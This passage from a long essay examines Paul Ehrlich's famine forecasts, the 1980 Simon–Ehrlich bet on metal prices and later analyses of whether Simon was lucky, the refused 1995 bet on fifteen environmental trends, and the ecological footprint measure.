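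Public alarm probably helped sustain the funding. In 1971 governments and foundations formed a group to fund international crop research, and its annual budget grew from about $20 million in 1972 to over $100 million by 1980. After the food shortages of the early 1970s, the 1974 World Food Conference set a target of ten million tons of food aid a year and called for a new fund for farming in poor countries. High grain prices were the immediate reason for the conference, but delegates had also heard for several years that mass famine was coming.

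Ehrlich can claim some of this credit, because he wrote in his prologue that rich countries must support programmes combining "ecologically sound agricultural development" with population control. But the relief operation in Bihar and the research that produced the new wheat and rice were finished before his book came out, so he could only have influenced later work, such as the improved varieties of the 1970s and 1980s.

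The credit also belongs to the general fear of hunger rather than to the forecast that famine was certain. That forecast led Ehrlich and the Paddocks to recommend cutting off food aid to India. American aid continued after their books appeared, so the warnings did less harm than they would have if Washington had followed that recommendation.

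## The Simon–Ehrlich wager and the dispute over luck

The American economist Julian Simon thought there had been no catastrophe for the warnings to avert. He argued that a growing population makes raw materials cheaper in the long run, and in 1980 Paul Ehrlich agreed to bet against him. Simon won, and people have argued ever since about whether he was right or just lucky.

### Simon's theory of scarcity

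Simon had once expected the world to run out of resources. According to the Hoover Institution, he changed his mind after reading *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), in which the economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse showed that 11 of 13 minerals had become cheaper in real terms between 1870 and 1956. Demand had almost certainly grown over those years, so supply must have grown faster.

Simon argued that as populations and incomes grow, people want more of a material, which raises its price. The high price then gives people reasons to use less of it, look for new deposits, invent substitutes and recycle. Ivory billiard balls, for example, became so expensive in the nineteenth century that inventors developed early plastics as a substitute. Simon wrote in the American Physical Society's *Resources and Population* that most people who search for new supplies fail, but the few successes leave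 humanity better off than if the shortage had never happened.

Most economists would accept that high prices encourage new supply. Simon made the bolder claim that the price will end up lower than before the shortage, and his evidence was that this had usually happened in the past. He also expected temporary price rises and did not say how long they could last, so if he had lost a ten-year bet, he could have said he was only early.

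### The terms of the bet

Writing in *Science* in 1980, Simon attacked the forecasts of scarcity. The argument continued in *Social Science Quarterly*, where he recalled Ehrlich's even-money bet against England's survival and proposed a more practical one. He offered to stake $10,000 that raw materials not controlled by governments, "including grain and oil", would not become more expensive in the long run. His opponent could choose the materials and any date more than a year away.

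Ehrlich accepted Simon's offer jointly with John Harte of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and John Holdren of the University of California, Berkeley, who later became Barack Obama's science adviser. Ehrlich wrote that they wanted to take the offer "before other greedy people jump in", according to *ECON*, a 1997 mailing-list post that quotes *Wired* magazine. Simon then cut the stake to $1,000. The three scientists complained about the reduction, according to Human Progress, a website that promotes Simon's ideas.

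They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. Reason's *Julian Simon* describes the bet as a futures contract in which Simon agreed to sell them the same quantities ten years later at the 1980 prices. Those prices were to be corrected for inflation, so the formula was:

payment to Ehrlich's side = value of the metals in 1990 − $1,000 × (consumer prices in 1990 ÷ consumer prices in 1980)

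If the result was negative, Ehrlich's side would pay Simon.

American consumer prices rose by about 58 percent over the decade, so the metals had to be worth about $1,580 in 1990 for the bet to end in a tie. Chromium fell from $3.90 a pound to $3.70, and tin from $8.72 to $3.88. The table's values for the other three metals are derived from the final payment.

| Metal | Cost in 1980 | Value needed in 1990 | Actual value in 1990 | Shortfall |
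|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | $200 | $316 | $190 | $126 |
| Tin | $200 | $316 | $89 | $227 |
| Copper, nickel and tungsten | $600 | $948 | $725 | $223 |
| Total | $1,000 | $1,580 | $1,004 | $576 |

In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, he enclosed a sheet of metal prices but no note.

The shortfall was $576 out of $1,580, so the basket lost 36 percent of its real value. Some accounts give a larger fall. A report carried by the American public radio station WFDD put the average fall at 50 percent, and other writers subtract the $576 from the original $1,000, which mixes 1990 dollars with 1980 dollars. Without the correction for inflation, the basket's value hardly changed, and Simon would have owed Ehrlich about four dollars.

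### How the losers explained it

The bet became famous in December 1990, when John Tierney wrote about it in The New York Times Magazine and cast Simon as the hero. Meadows (1991), a newspaper column by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, quotes Ehrlich as saying that the bet meant nothing. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says all is well as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich still expected the metals to become more expensive eventually, but called this "a minor point". He was more worried that the planet was losing its capacity to absorb the damage people did to it.

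Ehrlich's comparison takes for granted that a crash is coming. Simon didn't think the world was heading for one, and a decade of cheaper metals is at least weak evidence for his view. Ehrlich also didn't say when prices would rise.

Paul and Anne Ehrlich gave a fuller explanation in *Betrayal of Science and Reason* (1996). They wrote that the three scientists had known, and said at the time, that the metals were not critical indicators. The Ehrlichs considered soil, forests, groundwater and species diversity more important. By their account, the three accepted the bet anyway so that Simon could not accuse environmental scientists of refusing to back their views with money, and because they thought they had a good chance of winning, since all five metals had risen in price between 1950 and 1975.

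If Ehrlich and his colleagues did say before the bet that metals were a poor measure, their objection is more than an excuse, but it also means that winning would have proved as little as losing. They had also chosen the metals themselves, though Simon's offer let them pick almost any raw material with a market price.

The Ehrlichs also blamed the recession of the early 1980s, which had reduced demand for metals and which they attributed largely to the doubling of oil prices in 1979. Expensive oil had also raised the cost of mining and refining in 1980, and cheaper oil later lowered it. This explains part of the fall in metal prices, but it also weakens the Ehrlichs' original case. By the same reasoning, expensive oil helps to explain the high metal prices of the 1970s, which had encouraged the scientists to bet. The Ehrlichs also overstated the point by calling the oil price of 1990 unprecedentedly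 low. Oil had been cheaper in 1986, and its price had jumped in the last two months of the bet after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

They wrote that only three of the five metals had fallen in price, which is true only before adjusting for inflation. They added that copper had risen in real terms from $1,970 a ton in 1975 to $2,166 in 1989. But copper prices were in a slump in 1975, and the bet ran from 1980 to 1990.

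The history of tin supports both sides. In *The Bet* (2013), the Yale historian Paul Sabin describes how high prices in the late 1970s led manufacturers to switch to aluminium and plastic packaging, while miners opened rich deposits in the Brazilian Amazon. By the end of the 1980s Brazil produced about a quarter of the world's tin. Simon's theory predicts these responses. But an international cartel had been holding the price up, and when it ran out of money in 1985 the price fell by more than half within months. Tin accounts for about two-fifths of Ehrlich's payment, so a good part of Simon's winnings came from the cartel's collapse. Copper is a simpler case. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* attributes its fall in price to a new extraction method that let companies profit from ore they had previously left alone.

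Optimists have also blamed luck when they lost bets. In 1990 the climate scientist James Hansen bet the climatologist Hugh Ellsaesser $100 that one of the years from 1990 to 1992 would be the warmest on record by three different measures. Hansen won within six months. Ellsaesser told Meadows that Hansen had "lucked out" and that his own opinion had not changed.

### How often Ehrlich would have won

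*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) tested the claim that Simon was lucky by repeating the bet for each starting year from 1900, using US government price data. Each hypothetical bet began with equal dollar amounts of the five metals and was decided by the change in the basket's real price over ten years. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 bets, or 61.6 percent, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. He would also have won 59.5 percent of 25-year bets. The decade from 1980 to 1990 was one of the 15 worst for him.

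This shows that Simon's victory was not typical, but it does not show that metals were becoming scarcer. If a price repeatedly rose by 2 percent a year for 35 years, doubling, and then halved in a single year, it would have no long-run trend. Yet someone who bet on a rise would win 26 of every 36 ten-year bets, or 72 percent, losing only the ten that included the crash. Real metal prices behaved somewhat like this after the First World War. The Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking*, a review of Sabin's book, reports that Sabin attributed Ehrlich's high rate of hypothetical wins largely to the collapse of commodity prices after that war. Prices were so low afterwards that many later bets favoured a rise.

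The average gain is misleading for a similar reason. If a price halves in one decade and doubles in the next, it ends where it began, but the average of a 50 percent loss and a 100 percent gain is a 25 percent gain. One boom can also change the average a lot. An earlier version of the study, *Luck or Skill?* (2009), covered 98 bets ending by 2007 and found an average gain of 10.5 percent. If the later version changed nothing except to add the 1998–2008 bet, that bet must have returned roughly 240 percent to raise the average to 12.8 percent. Metals were cheap in 1998, and China's building boom then made them expensive.

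The 99 bets also overlap, since a bet that starts in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one that starts in 1951. Only ten separate decades fit into the period. A fair coin tossed ten times has a 38 percent chance of landing heads at least six times, so a win rate near 60 percent is weak evidence that Ehrlich had the better side of the bet.

In Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), the researcher Hannah Ritchie scored each metal separately and used only decades that begin in a round year, such as 1920 to 1930. Ehrlich and Simon each won about half of these bets. Ritchie agrees that Simon had some luck, because nickel and chromium were more expensive in 1989 than in 1980, and he would have lost on both if the bet had ended a year earlier. But she thinks the long run favours his view, because the real prices of the five metals are similar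 to those in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year.

### Measuring prices in hours of work

Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy re-examined the bet for Human Progress using "time prices", the hours of work needed to buy something, calculated by dividing its money price by the hourly wage. On this measure, Simon would have won 54.2 percent of 110 ten-year bets between 1900 and 2019.

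| Analysis | Prices compared with | Bets | Won by Ehrlich | Won by Simon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Consumer prices | 99 ten-year periods | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Our World in Data | Consumer prices | Each metal in each calendar decade | About half | About half |
| Human Progress | Wages | 110 ten-year periods | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| Human Progress, war years removed | Wages | 73 ten-year periods | 30.1% | 69.9% |

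The choice of measure matters even more over the whole period. Between 1900 and 2019, the money price of the basket and American consumer prices both rose about thirtyfold, so the real price was roughly flat, as Ritchie found. But the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers rose about 236-fold, so the time price fell to about 13 percent of its 1900 level.

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The real price shows whether metals have become more expensive relative to other goods, which is what Simon and Ehrlich bet on. The time price shows whether workers can afford more metal. Using the time price fits Simon's broader claim that people's lives were improving, but it also makes it easier for him to win. Wages rise mainly because workers produce more of everything, so a metal could become steadily scarcer relative to other goods and still take less work to buy.

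Removing the war years is harder to justify. The contract would have been void if the United States had been at war when it ended, so Pooley and Tupy dropped 37 of the 110 bets, counting the War on Terror as a war. This exclusion removes much of the commodity boom of the 2000s, when Ehrlich would have won easily, although Chinese demand drove that boom far more than fighting in Afghanistan or Iraq did.

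Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, tried changing the basket instead. Simon would also have won between 1980 and 1990 if the bet had covered all 42 commodities in a long-run price index compiled by the economist David Jacks. The scientists' choice of metals therefore did not cost them the bet. The end date matters more. Grantham calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five metals if the bet had run to 2011, but by 2024 only copper and chromium were above their real prices of 1980. (Kirchner's tungsten data stop in 2019.)

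The bet also began when metals were expensive. Weeks (2011), in *"Betting the Planet" revisited*, quotes *The Economist*'s view that Ehrlich bet at a cyclical peak but that Simon had the century's trend on his side. The high starting prices were lucky for Simon, but the two sides also disagreed about what such prices meant. Simon's theory implies that high prices bring new supply and then fall, whereas Ehrlich and his colleagues took them as a sign that scarcity had begun. Prices can fall from a peak even while the long-run trend is upward, so the fall did not by itself prove Simon right about the trend.

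In *Better lucky than good*, Emmett and Grabowski (2022) analyse the bet as a short sale, in which a trader profits if an asset falls in price. Simon's possible winnings were limited because metal prices cannot fall below zero, but his possible losses were unlimited. They conclude that a careful choice of metals and amounts, using only information available in 1980, would have given Ehrlich a better than even chance of winning. If so, Simon took a real risk by letting his opponents choose, and they used that advantage poorly.

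### Sabin's verdict on both men

Sabin thinks Simon was lucky and that Ehrlich's group "only tenuously understood economics and commodity markets". In his final chapter, *Betting the Future of the Planet*, he argues that each man made a contribution that the other refused to acknowledge. Ehrlich and other environmental scientists showed how deeply people depend on nature and how they were changing the planet, while Simon showed how people and markets adapt to scarcity. But their hostility led both men to exaggerate, and Sabin thinks it helped turn later arguments about the environment, especially climate change, into a choice between doom and complacency.

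Ronald Bailey objects in Reason's *Betting on Humanity's Future* that Sabin spreads the blame too evenly, because Simon's predictions were mostly right and Ehrlich's were mostly wrong. Sabin accepts that the past forty years did not go as Ehrlich predicted, and Bailey is right that a fair account should not treat the two records as equal. But Sabin's complaint is about how both men argued. Simon was right about metal prices, but he later claimed that every long-run trend in human welfare was improving, which was much more than the prices of five metals could support.

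### What metal prices leave out

Meadows reported another objection, that Ehrlich had bet on the wrong measure. Governments, cartels and speculators move metal prices, and the prices leave out much of the environmental damage from mining. A better test of depletion might be the quality of the remaining ore or the effort needed to find more. Ehrlich would have had a strong case on ore quality. Copper miners in the early twentieth century commonly dug ore with at least 2 percent copper, and most now work ore with well under 1 percent. Copper is being depleted in this sense, but its real price has not risen to match, because miners have so far found ways to process poor ore cheaply.

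*Paul Ehrlich and The Bet*, a tribute by a friend published on Legal Planet days after Ehrlich's death in March 2026, argues that Ehrlich had won in many respects. It reports that he later admitted he had not known enough economics in 1980 to appreciate how markets could bring commodity prices down. He also came to think that the most important benefits people get from nature are public goods, such as a stable climate and clean air. Nobody owns or sells these goods, so when they become scarce, no price rises to trigger the responses Simon described. Governments have to supply the missing incentive, for example by taxing carbon emissions.

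This is a sound objection to using the bet as an argument against environmental regulation, since carbon dioxide has built up while the price of copper has gone up and down. But the objection does not apply to the famine forecasts, because people buy and sell food. When grain becomes scarce, its price rises and farmers plant more, as they did after 1974 and 2008. So the markets that Ehrlich said he had underestimated were relevant to his 1968 forecasts as well as to his bet.

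### What one ten-year bet can show

The slower a price trend is, the longer a bet must last to reveal it. If growing scarcity raised the real price of metals by 2 percent a year, they would cost 22 percent more after ten years, and a recession or a cartel's collapse could easily hide the increase. After fifty years they would cost 2.7 times as much, an increase much harder to hide. Metal prices have been roughly flat since 1900, and this is better evidence for Simon than the bet he won.

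The result of a ten-year bet is still some evidence about which theory is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that metals had a 70 percent chance of becoming more expensive over the decade if Ehrlich's theory was true and a 40 percent chance if Simon's was. Simon then had a 30 percent chance of winning if Ehrlich's theory was true and a 60 percent chance if his own was, so his win should halve the odds in favour of Ehrlich's theory. Someone who had been 75 percent sure that Ehrlich was right should then have been 60 percent sure. On these numbers, Ehrlich was wrong to say that the bet meant nothing, and the common belief that it settled the argument is also wrong.

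The bet was also an indirect test of a theory about famine. Simon's offer had included grain, so the three scientists could have chosen wheat or rice and bet directly on the shortage that Ehrlich had been predicting for more than a decade. They would also have lost a bet on wheat, which was cheaper in 1990 than in 1980 even before adjusting for inflation.

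## The 1995 counter-offer on fifteen environmental trends

After Julian Simon won the 1980 bet on metal prices, he offered another bet that went beyond raw materials. On 12 May 1995 he wrote in the San Francisco Chronicle that "every measure of material and environmental welfare" had improved in the United States and the world. According to The Scientist's *Notebook*, he challenged environmentalists to bet on whether "any trend pertaining to material human welfare" would get worse.

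Paul Ehrlich and Stephen Schneider, a climatologist who also taught at Stanford, answered in the same newspaper within days. They named fifteen trends they expected to worsen over ten years and offered to stake $1,000 on each.

### The fifteen trends

The economist Bryan Caplan later reprinted the full list on Econlib. It falls into four groups.

| Group | What Ehrlich and Schneider expected between 1994 and 2004 |
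|---|---|
| Atmosphere | Higher temperatures; more carbon dioxide; more nitrous oxide; more ozone in the lower atmosphere; significantly higher sulphur dioxide emissions in Asia |
| Land and food | Less fertile cropland per person; less agricultural soil per person; less rice and wheat grown per person; less firewood per person in developing countries |
| Ecosystems | Significantly less virgin tropical moist forest; a smaller ocean fish catch per person; fewer plant and animal species |
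| Health and inequality | More AIDS deaths; lower sperm counts and more reproductive disorders; a wider wealth gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity |

Ehrlich and Schneider said they chose so many trends to keep a statistical fluke from deciding the result. For the same reason, they used three-year averages for temperature and for rice and wheat. But several trends move together. Cropland per person and soil per person, for example, both fall whenever population grows faster than farmland, so the list contained fewer than fifteen independent tests.

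The Ehrlichs later called the offer "betting foolishness" and gave three aims for it (quoted in Econlib, 2008). They hoped to make Simon retract his claim about all trends, to win $10,000 to $15,000 from him for environmental charities, or to show the public that he would not back his rhetoric with money. They said they had achieved the third.

### Why Simon refused

Simon told the Chronicle that he did not offer to bet on "particular physical conditions such as the ozone layer". Schneider replied in the American Physical Society's newsletter that the decline of the ozone layer was surely a negative measure of environmental welfare. He was right about the harm, because the layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. But the list included ozone near the ground, a pollutant that damages lungs and crops, and not the ozone layer, which is in the stratosphere.

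That made Simon's refusal harder to defend. In another version of his challenge, which Matt Ridley reproduces, he had suggested "some measure of air or water pollution" as a trend an opponent might pick. Ground-level ozone and sulphur dioxide both fit that description.

Simon gave a fuller explanation in a 1997 interview with *Skeptic* magazine. He compared himself to someone who predicts that athletes will perform better at the next Olympics than at the last. He said Ehrlich and Schneider wanted to bet instead on "the conditions of the track, or the weather, or the officials". Simon wanted to bet on how well people lived, and he thought the fifteen trends measured only their surroundings.

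Collins (2011), in *The Simon-Ehrlich bet*, accepts that human welfare will probably improve but points out that it would improve more with healthier ecosystems. People in 2050 could be richer than today but poorer than they would otherwise have been. Looking only at welfare also overlooks the delay before environmental damage affects people. In Punjab, for example, groundwater measurements reveal a problem long before harvest measurements do.

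According to *Care to Wager Again?*, a two-part study of the offer by Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), Simon had two other reasons. He thought that some kinds of pollution rise while a poor country industrialises and fall once its people are rich enough to pay for cleaner air, a pattern economists call the environmental Kuznets curve. On this view, rising sulphur dioxide in Asia was an expected stage of development.

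He also blamed governments for much environmental damage. Vincent Geloso, one of the three authors, develops this point in an article for AIER, an American free-market institute. Many governments subsidise fuel, and he cites studies estimating that ending the subsidies would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 36 percent. This is a conditions-not-met defence, since it limits Simon's optimism to places where governments let markets work. Simon's original 1980 offer included that condition by excluding government-controlled materials, but his 1995 challenge to bet on any trend had no such exclusion.

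### How the trends turned out

Pierre Desrochers, Geloso and Joanna Szurmak searched the scientific literature for data on each of the fifteen trends. They used data on a related quantity where nobody had measured exactly what Ehrlich and Schneider described, and marked the doubtful substitutes as problematic. "Fertile cropland", for example, is not a standard statistic, but they awarded that item to Ehrlich and Schneider, reasoning that population had grown far too fast for new fields to keep up.

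A later assessment of the 1994–2004 outcomes gave eleven trends to Ehrlich and Schneider and one to Simon, and left three undecided. If the undecided trends had been void, Simon would have owed a net $10,000, the bottom of the range the Ehrlichs had hoped to win.

Desrochers and colleagues then extended each series to the latest available data. Ehrlich and Schneider still won nine, Simon won three, and three remained uncertain. Two more trends were moving in Simon's favor.

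They also checked the measures that Simon had said he would rather use, which included life expectancy, illness, calories, food prices, fish consumption and deaths from skin cancer. Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, a later article by Caplan, quotes their main results:

| Simon's measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Up by 2.6 years between 1994 and 2004, to 68.7, and by another 3.9 years by 2018 |
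| Calories per person | Rose between 1994 and 2004 |
| Fish consumption per person, including farmed fish | Rose 7 percent by 2004 and a further 17 percent by 2015 |
| Skin cancer, adjusted for age | Became slightly more common after 1995 |

Simon would have lost only on skin cancer, which he had suggested as a way to measure the harm from a thinner ozone layer.

Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events had largely vindicated Simon's optimism. That is a reasonable judgement about human welfare, but the extended scores support it only weakly, because Ehrlich and Schneider still lead nine to three. The conclusion depends mostly on replacing their measures with Simon's. Extending the period is a fair test of Simon's claim about long-run trends, but it cannot change who would have won a ten-year bet.

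### What makes a bet informative

A bet helps to decide between two theories only if they give the outcome different probabilities. If both make the outcome almost certain, winning the bet is almost no evidence for one theory over the other. One of Caplan's readers made a similar point by asking what he would win by betting that the sun would rise tomorrow.

Suppose Ehrlich's theory is that growth in population and consumption will soon make people worse off, and Simon's is that their lives will keep improving. The table applies the rule to three of the fifteen trends and to one of Simon's measures. All four outcomes happened, but the probabilities are invented.

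| Outcome in 2004 compared with 1994 | Chance if Ehrlich is right | Chance if Simon is right | Odds on Ehrlich's theory multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More carbon dioxide in the air | 99% | 99% | 1.00 |
| Less cropland per person | 99% | 97% | 1.02 |
| More AIDS deaths | 95% | 80% | 1.19 |
| No fall in calories per person | 40% | 90% | 0.44 |

Someone who began 75 percent sure of Ehrlich's theory would be about 78 percent sure after Ehrlich won all three of his items. The calorie result alone would lower that person's confidence from 75 to 57 percent.

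**Carbon dioxide** rose from about 359 parts per million in 1994 to about 378 in 2004. This was predictable, because the concentration keeps rising unless the world cuts its emissions roughly in half, and Simon did not predict a fall. A 1997 mailing-list post, *Simon vs Ehrlich*, recalls that he refused this item because he thought it unclear whether the composition of the air affected human welfare. That was a poor argument, since warming can damage harvests and homes, but Ehrlich and Schneider could have tested it by betting on the damage. They justified their temperature item by the threat of more droughts and floods, so they could have offered a bet on how many people those disasters would kill.

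**Cropland per person.** World population grew by about 14 percent in those ten years, and the area of cropland hardly changed. Simon had expected this measure to fall, because better farming needs less land to feed each person. The two theories disagree about what happens next, which a simple identity makes clear:

food per person = cropland per person × food grown per unit of cropland

With 14 percent more people on the same land, food per person falls unless yields rise by at least 14 percent. Ehrlich doubted that farmers could keep raising yields fast enough, and Simon was confident they could. A bet on food per person would have tested this disagreement, while a bet on land per person would have tested only whether population grew. Between 1994 and 2004, cereal yields rose by nearly 20 percent.

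The rice and wheat item came closer to testing food supply, and Ehrlich and Schneider would have won it. An Econlib reader calculated from UN and US data that the world grew 196.6 kilograms of the two crops per person in 1992–94 and 186.8 kilograms in 2002–04, a fall of 5 percent. However, real food prices were near a historic low in 2002–04 and people were getting more calories, so the fall was not a sign of growing hunger. Caplan had asked why the item covered two crops instead of calories.

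AIDS deaths were the strongest item on the list. Simon could not reasonably dismiss them as an indirect measure of welfare, and he had himself proposed betting on mortality. Annual deaths roughly doubled between 1994 and 2004, to about two million. But an untreated infection usually took around ten years to kill, so many of the people who would die by 2004 already had the virus when Ehrlich and Schneider made their offer. An optimist who expected medicine to defeat AIDS eventually could still have expected more deaths in 2004. A thirty-year bet would have been a better test of the two sides' theories, because deaths peaked around 2004 and treatment had reduced them to about 630,000 a year by 2024, fewer than in 1994.

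Who is betting also affects how informative a trend is. The temperature item was a weak test of Simon's theory, and it began from a low base because the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had cooled the Earth for a couple of years. But temperature bets can be informative between climate scientists who disagree. RealClimate (2005) describes an attempt to arrange one with Richard Lindzen, an American atmospheric physicist who thought the climate as likely to cool as to warm over the next twenty years. If mainstream scientists gave warming a 95 percent chance and Lindzen gave it 50 percent, warming would nearly double the odds in favour of the mainstream view. Rahmstorf, Mann and colleagues (2008) offered to bet against a published forecast that 2000–2010 would be slightly cooler than 1994–2004, after checking that the forecasters meant it seriously.

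Simon's measures also had a weakness. The table is based on the assumption that Ehrlich expected people to become worse off soon. If he expected environmental damage to hurt them only after several decades, his theory would also predict that calories and life expectancy would probably rise until 2004, and Simon's victories would reveal little about who was right. Only a much longer bet on welfare could test that version of the theory.

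### Who avoided the question

Allies of both men have treated the refused offer as a victory. The American conservationist Dave Foreman urges in MAHB's *The Great Ehrlich-Simon Bet Myth* (2014) that anyone who mentions the metals bet should have the later one "thrown in their face". Caplan replies that anybody can offer terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept. He argues that a bet is good evidence because both sides agree beforehand that the measure counts, a standard by which nobody won in 1995.

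Simon failed to honour the challenge he had published. He had invited opponents to choose the trend, and at least AIDS deaths and air pollution fell within his terms. They also contradicted his statement that every measure had improved. He seems to have noticed this problem, because in March 1996 he wrote in the American Physical Society's newsletter that "almost every measure" of welfare showed improvement. Yet in the same article he repeated his open offer, telling readers, "You pick the trend, the country, and the future year."

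Ehrlich and Schneider left famine, the death rate and life expectancy out of their fifteen trends, although Ehrlich had become famous by predicting mass starvation. Ehrlich also would not repeat his earlier bet on metal prices. In a passage that Bradley (2021) reprints in *The Special Case of Paul Ehrlich*, Simon quotes Ehrlich as telling the BBC that the metals had been "an excellent bet" that he happened to lose, and asks why he would not then make it again. Ehrlich had also said he had "no doubt" that food would become scarce enough in the next century to be expensive even in the United States. He could have turned that prediction into a bet by naming a price and a year.

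When Simon proposed life expectancy and similar measures instead, Ehrlich and Schneider refused to change the terms. The Ehrlichs also argued that people should concentrate on the trends that need fixing, regardless of how the others are changing. That is good advice for a government deciding what to regulate, but a list of trends chosen because they are getting worse cannot show whether life as a whole is getting better or worse.

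Caplan thinks the episode had one benefit, because the prospect of losing money made Ehrlich replace his predictions of mass starvation with fifteen mild claims. The list is milder, but Ehrlich may have chosen trends he was sure to win on while believing as firmly as before in a coming disaster. In 2018 he still called the collapse of civilisation a near certainty.

In 1996, Simon bet David South, a forestry professor at Auburn University, $1,000 that the real price of timber would fall over five years. The price rose, and Simon paid early, in 1997. He died in February 1998, before he and Ehrlich could agree on a second bet.

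## From famine to ecological footprint and planetary boundaries

Only two or three of the fifteen trends that Ehrlich and Schneider chose in 1995 concerned food, and none concerned famine. By then Paul and Anne Ehrlich were judging the world mainly by the state of its climate, forests and oceans. Two scientific measures of that state, the ecological footprint and planetary boundaries, have since become well known. By both measures conditions are getting worse, which can make the 1968 warnings look sound after all.

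### The claim that the book was too optimistic

In their 2009 essay, the Ehrlichs suggested that the worst fault of *The Population Bomb* may have been an excess of optimism about what lay ahead. They explained that in 1968 scientists thought carbon dioxide was the only greenhouse gas likely to cause serious warming, and many expected dust and aircraft trails to cancel its effect. Nobody yet knew that the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer.

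Ehrlich wrote in the book that carbon dioxide was strengthening the greenhouse effect, that dust and aircraft trails were working against it, and that nobody could predict the overall result. This was a fair summary of what scientists knew at the time. Carbon dioxide in the air has since risen from about 323 to about 426 parts per million.

Ehrlich underestimated one danger but greatly overestimated another. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that heart disease will kill him within ten years. Forty years later the patient's heart is still sound, but a scan shows that his kidneys are failing. The doctor is right to be worried and could not have seen the kidney damage earlier, but it would be strange to call the original diagnosis too optimistic.

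### The 2013 paper on collapse

Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2013), in *Can a Collapse of Global Civilization be Avoided?*, made the new argument in a journal of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. They wrote that environmental problems had helped to destroy many earlier civilisations and that "now, for the first time, a global collapse appears likely". They blamed overpopulation, overconsumption by the rich and poor choices of technology. They thought people could still avoid a collapse this century, but that the chances of doing so were small. The Royal Society's *Can a collapse of global civilization be avoided?* (2013), a news item about the paper, reported that people could avoid a collapse but not that the chances were small.

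Famine was still part of the argument in 2013. The Ehrlichs thought collapse might come as a "gradual breakdown" caused by famines, epidemics and resource shortages (IPS, *Experts Fear Collapse of Global Civilisation*, 2013). Ehrlich also told the news agency that billions of people would probably die. But famine was now one possible result of environmental damage, whereas in 1968 it was the event that would show whether he was right. That November, in *Overpopulation and the Collapse of Civilization*, Ehrlich (2013) listed the main threats as climate disruption, lost species, poisons, acid oceans, disease, depleted resources and wars over them, but did not include famine.

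In *Why a collapse of global civilization will be avoided*, the Cambridge engineer Michael Kelly (2013) replied in the same journal that neo-Malthusians had "proved comprehensively wrong so far". He argued that people already wasted enough food to feed the two billion more expected by 2050, and that one smartphone now replaced a dozen bulky devices. These points were reasonable, but he also disputed mainstream climate science and cited with approval a projection that the world would get cooler until 2030. That projection has gone badly wrong, since every year from 2015 to 2025 was warmer than any year before 2015.

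Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2013) answered in *Future collapse* by asking whether they and Malthus had really been wrong about food. They wrote that about 850 million people were undernourished, and that the whole world had only about a billion people when Malthus was alive. The comparison makes hunger look worse than it was, because 850 million was 12 percent of the world's population in 2013, about half the undernourished share in 1968.

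The Ehrlichs accepted that the world's farms already grew enough to nourish everyone if people shared it equally. They feared that climate disruption would later make this impossible. They also said harvests were already falling behind projected needs, citing a study of whether yields were rising fast enough to double crop production by 2050. But they expected population to grow by only about 35 percent over that period. Harvests could therefore fall well short of doubling and still provide more food per person, though richer diets and biofuels would use up some of the gain.

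### How to count in Earths

The Ehrlichs also wrote that people needed "another half of a planet" to keep living as they did. That figure comes from the ecological footprint, a method that two researchers at the University of British Columbia developed in the 1990s. It compares how much people take from nature in a year with how much nature can renew. One of the researchers later founded the Global Footprint Network, which publishes the best-known results.

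The ecological footprint is measured in global hectares. A global hectare is a hectare of land or sea with the world's average biological productivity. To measure demand for a crop, analysts divide the tons people consume by the world-average yield to get an area of cropland. They then multiply by about 2.5, because cropland is that much more productive than the average hectare. If wheat yields 3 tons per hectare, a person who uses 300 kilograms a year needs 0.1 hectares of cropland, or 0.25 global hectares. Analysts do similar calculations for grazing land, forests, fishing grounds and land under buildings.

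The sixth category is an imaginary forest. Analysts calculate how much additional forest it would take to absorb the carbon dioxide that people emit and the oceans don't take up. In the accounts for 2008, the oceans absorbed 28 percent and an average hectare of forest absorbed 3.56 tons a year. A hectare of forest counted as 1.26 global hectares, so each ton of carbon dioxide needed

0.72 ÷ 3.56 × 1.26 ≈ 0.25 global hectares.

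The footprint is the total for all six categories. Biocapacity, the supply side, is the area of productive land and sea that exists, converted to the same unit. The number of "Earths" is the footprint divided by biocapacity.

| World accounts for 2008 | Billion global hectares |
|---|---|
| Footprint of carbon dioxide | 10.0 |
| Footprint of everything else | 8.2 |
| Total footprint | 18.2 |
| Biocapacity | 12.0 |
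| Earths used | 1.52 |

The Global Footprint Network (2026) puts the latest figure at 1.73 Earths. It also expresses this as Earth Overshoot Day, the date by which people have used as much as nature can renew in the whole year. Dividing 365 days by 1.73 gives 211 days, so the date in 2026 was 30 July. The chart in the network's *Past Earth Overshoot Days* shows that overshoot began in 1973 and has continued ever since.

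Overshoot had worsened since 2025, when the date was 24 July, even though the 2026 date was later. The Global Footprint Network's *How the Date of Earth Overshoot Day 2026 Was Calculated* (2026) explains that researchers had raised their estimate of how much carbon the oceans absorb. This and some smaller revisions moved the date eight days later, while the real worsening moved it two days earlier. The network was open about the revisions, but they changed the date four times as much as a year of human activity did.

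### The argument over carbon

Blomqvist, Brook and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Shoe Fit?* (2013) that the imaginary forest accounts for the entire global overshoot. Without carbon, biocapacity in 2008 was about 45 percent larger than the footprint. Three of the six authors worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, but anyone can check this result from the table.

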